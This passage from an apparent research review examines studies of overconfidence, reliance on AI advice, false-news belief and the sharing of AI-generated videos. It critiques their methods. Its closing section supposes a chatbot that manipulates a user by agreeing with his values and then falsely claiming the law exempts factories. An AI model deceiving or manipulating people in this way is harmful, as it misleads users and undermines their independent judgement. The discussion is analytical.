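He et al. conclude that overestimating themselves leads people to rely too little on AI, but ignoring the AI could also have caused the overestimation. Suppose Ben and Dev each get two of the six problems right at first, and each expects to finish with four. Dev takes the AI's answer every time and finishes with four, so his estimate is accurate. Ben keeps his own answers and finishes with two, so he counts as an overestimator. They were equally confident, and Ben overestimated his score only because he ignored the AI. Asking people to estimate their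 score before they saw any advice would have avoided this problem.

The last row of the table is odd. Taken literally, it means that overestimators gave up 73 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, although they switched in only 32 percent of all disagreements. The AI was wrong on only two problems per set, so many people would have had no right answer to keep. If the researchers counted those people as zero, the figure in the table would be too low. I wouldn't use it as evidence that overestimators follow bad advice.

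### A tutorial that may not have changed much

About half of the participants then got a tutorial with feedback on four more problems and explanations of their mistakes. Among the 87 of them who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. The table shows how their performance changed between the first and second sets.

| Self-assessment on the first set | Right answers | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right |
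|---|---|---|
| Overestimated (50 people) | 46% → 51% | 24% → 36% |
| Underestimated (37 people) | 73% → 55% | 68% → 45% |

He et al. suggest that the tutorial helped overestimators and may have made underestimators too sure of themselves. Regression to the mean would bring the two groups' scores closer together even without a tutorial.

Comparing these changes with those of people who didn't get the tutorial would have helped separate the two explanations, but the published before-and-after tests include only people who got it. When the researchers compared everyone's results on the second set, the tutorial had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

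### Tested AI knowledge in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Half the recommendations were wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' AI knowledge with two quiz questions. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores switched their answers an estimated 22 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent among those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much.

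Participants reported where they had heard about AI, but not how well they thought they understood it, so the study can't show that anyone overestimated their AI knowledge. The estimate for the top of the scale is also weak, because only 25 participants got full marks on both questions.

The study measured self-confidence by the number of practice rounds a person got right, which is a measure of tested skill. After AI advice, people who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent of the time for those who got all five right. Participants saw their practice results, so those who did well had good reason to be confident. The comparison is therefore more informative about people like Anna than about people like Ben.

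Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On average, the cadets scored nearly twice as high on tested AI knowledge. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted them, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of these rounds.

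AI knowledge doesn't clearly explain the cadets' advantage. In a regression limited to cases where the advice was wrong, an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience didn't predict who followed the advice, but being a cadet did. Cadets also differ from the public in training and in their reasons for taking the task seriously, and they took part three years after the public did.

### Overrating work done with a chatbot

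In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues mentioned earlier, people could consult ChatGPT before giving any answer, and they overestimated their scores. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a bonus for accurate estimates didn't remove the overestimation in the second experiment, which had 452 participants. Most participants pasted in the questions and accepted the answers with little checking.

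Here, overestimation was associated with accepting an AI's answers rather than rejecting them. The difference from He and colleagues' result may arise because their participants had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, so they had their own answer to defend. In the "I don't know" experiments, as here, people could see the AI's answer before giving their own, and they usually accepted it.

Confidence in one's own ability may also encourage people to check AI output. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers. Workers who were more confident in their own abilities reported evaluating AI output more actively, while those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports, so the confident workers may simply have been more skilled.

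### Belief in false headlines

Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, asked 8,285 Americans to judge whether Facebook headlines were accurate, then to rate their ability to spot false news compared with other people's. The researchers measured overplacement, rather than overestimation of a score, by subtracting each person's actual percentile from the one they claimed. On average, people placed themselves 22 percentiles too high, and according to the University of Exeter, about 20 percent were at least 50 percentiles too high.

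People with larger gaps visited more untrustworthy websites and were worse at telling true claims about current events from false ones. They were also more willing to like or share false stories, especially ones that suited their politics.

Some of these results may reflect only low performance, since people who judge headlines poorly probably also believe other false claims, whatever they think of their own ability. *Overconfidence in news judgement* (University of Utah, 2021) acknowledges that the study can't show whether overconfidence has a causal effect.

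In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) used a measure that mostly avoids the problem. They asked people to identify six images so blurred that the answers were largely guesswork, then to estimate how many they had got right. These estimates were almost uncorrelated with people's scores (−0.02), so a high estimate reflected general confidence rather than skill. Participants then judged 20 headlines, half of them false, and rated their confidence in each judgement.

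Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. The table shows how it changed with each standard deviation increase in confidence. A positive number means better discernment.

| Type of confidence | First sample (503 people) | Second sample (498 people) |
|---|---|---|
| General confidence | −6.6 points | −1.6 points, not significant |
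| Confidence in the specific judgement | +9.6 points | +13.3 points |

The first sample supports the idea that generally overconfident people believe more false news, but the second doesn't. In both samples, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they felt sure of a particular judgement. A single self-rating of ability can therefore be a misleading measure of how much people know about a given question.

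Confidence may be a better guide to whether people check a story than to whether they judge it correctly. *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* found that confidence did not reliably predict accuracy, but people who felt less sure were keener to get more information. This supports the argument that Ben is exposed because he doesn't think there is anything to look up. The news in the study was deliberately ambiguous, which may be why confidence predicted accuracy less well than in the study by Banerjee and colleagues.

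### Sharing AI-generated videos

Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to share each video with family or friends, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each of the three forms of overconfidence predicted more willingness to share when the researchers analysed it separately. When they analysed all three together, only overprecision still did, and willingness was 0.33 points higher for each standard deviation of overprecision.

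Greater overprecision was associated with more willingness to share videos people believed were human-made and less willingness to share those they believed were AI-generated. Excessive certainty seems to have made people act more strongly on what they had already concluded, but they gave all of these answers about the same video, so the result doesn't establish cause and effect.

People who rated their AI literacy highly also overestimated themselves more, even though they did better at the task. This is partly circular, because the literacy questions asked people how well they could recognise AI. People may also share a video because it is funny, so willingness to share does not necessarily indicate belief.

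### Rejecting scientific consensus

In 2022, Nicholas Light and colleagues reported five studies of people who disagree with the scientific consensus on issues such as vaccines and genetically modified food. The strongest opponents scored lowest on knowledge tests but rated their own knowledge highest. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* cites earlier research that found similar patterns for vaccines and genetically modified food.

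This resembles Ben rejecting a correct claim about the carbon tax, but people may also claim to understand an issue because they already hold a strong view on it. These comparisons are evidence about who disagrees with scientists, but not about who would change their mind, because nobody had to respond to a new argument.

By contrast, *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people with higher self-rated knowledge were more likely to agree with scientists about both genetically modified food and global warming. The findings are compatible if people at both extremes consider themselves well informed. A small group of confident opponents can exist even when confidence correlates with agreement in the population as a whole.

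### Claims that fit and claims that don't

If overestimators trust their own judgement too much, they should resist claims that contradict their views and welcome claims that support them. The table compares the results with this prediction.

| Study | Relation of the claim to people's own view | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Contradicted their answer | Overestimators switched less | Yes, but ignoring the AI could have created the overestimation |
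| Light and colleagues | Scientific consensus contradicted their attitude | The strongest opponents had low scores and high self-ratings | Yes, but the attitude may have come first |
| Lyons and colleagues | Some false stories suited their politics and some didn't | Overconfident people were more willing to share false stories, especially those that suited them | Yes |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Mixed | General confidence went with worse discernment in one of two samples | Unclear |
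| Xue and colleagues | People judged the source themselves | Overprecision went with more sharing of videos they thought were human-made and less of the others | Yes, for sharing |
| Fernandes and colleagues | People could see the AI's answer before choosing their own | They accepted the AI's answers and overrated the results | No |

The prediction is fairly accurate when people already have a view but fails when they don't. It may therefore apply to Ben on the carbon tax but not on an obscure policy he has never thought about. If a chatbot explained that policy to him, he might accept the explanation and soon feel that he had understood the policy all along.

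But low tested knowledge could explain most of the results, regardless of confidence. A person who knows little can't see why good advice is right or why a false headline is wrong. Carla might make the same mistakes as Ben for this reason, even though she knows her limits. An overconfidence score that is simply self-assessment minus performance can't separate the two explanations. The blurred images can, but the results differed between two samples. The result on politically congenial stories is harder to explain by ignorance alone, because ignorance should make people worse at judging uncongenial stories too. Even so, strong partisans may both rate themselves highly and share whatever helps their side.

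### What a chatbot can do that a headline can't

None of these studies measured whether an argument changed people's policy opinions. In the advice experiments, people mostly saw only a recommendation, sometimes with key phrases highlighted. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded far more people to abandon correct answers they were confident in than a one-line message did. People who overestimate themselves may therefore ignore an unexplained answer but still be persuaded by an explanation.

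A headline can't respond to a reader's objection, but a chatbot can ask Ben why he disagrees and try again. It can also use claims he likes to lead him to a conclusion he would otherwise resist. If Ben supports the carbon tax because he wants factories to pay, a chatbot arguing against the tax could agree that factories should pay, then falsely tell him that the law exempts them. The claim fits his suspicion that polluters avoid paying, and accepting it would give him a reason to oppose the tax. If an experiment classed messages only by whether they argued for or against his position, Ben would be recorded as giving in to an opposing argument, even though he had trusted his own judgement throughout.
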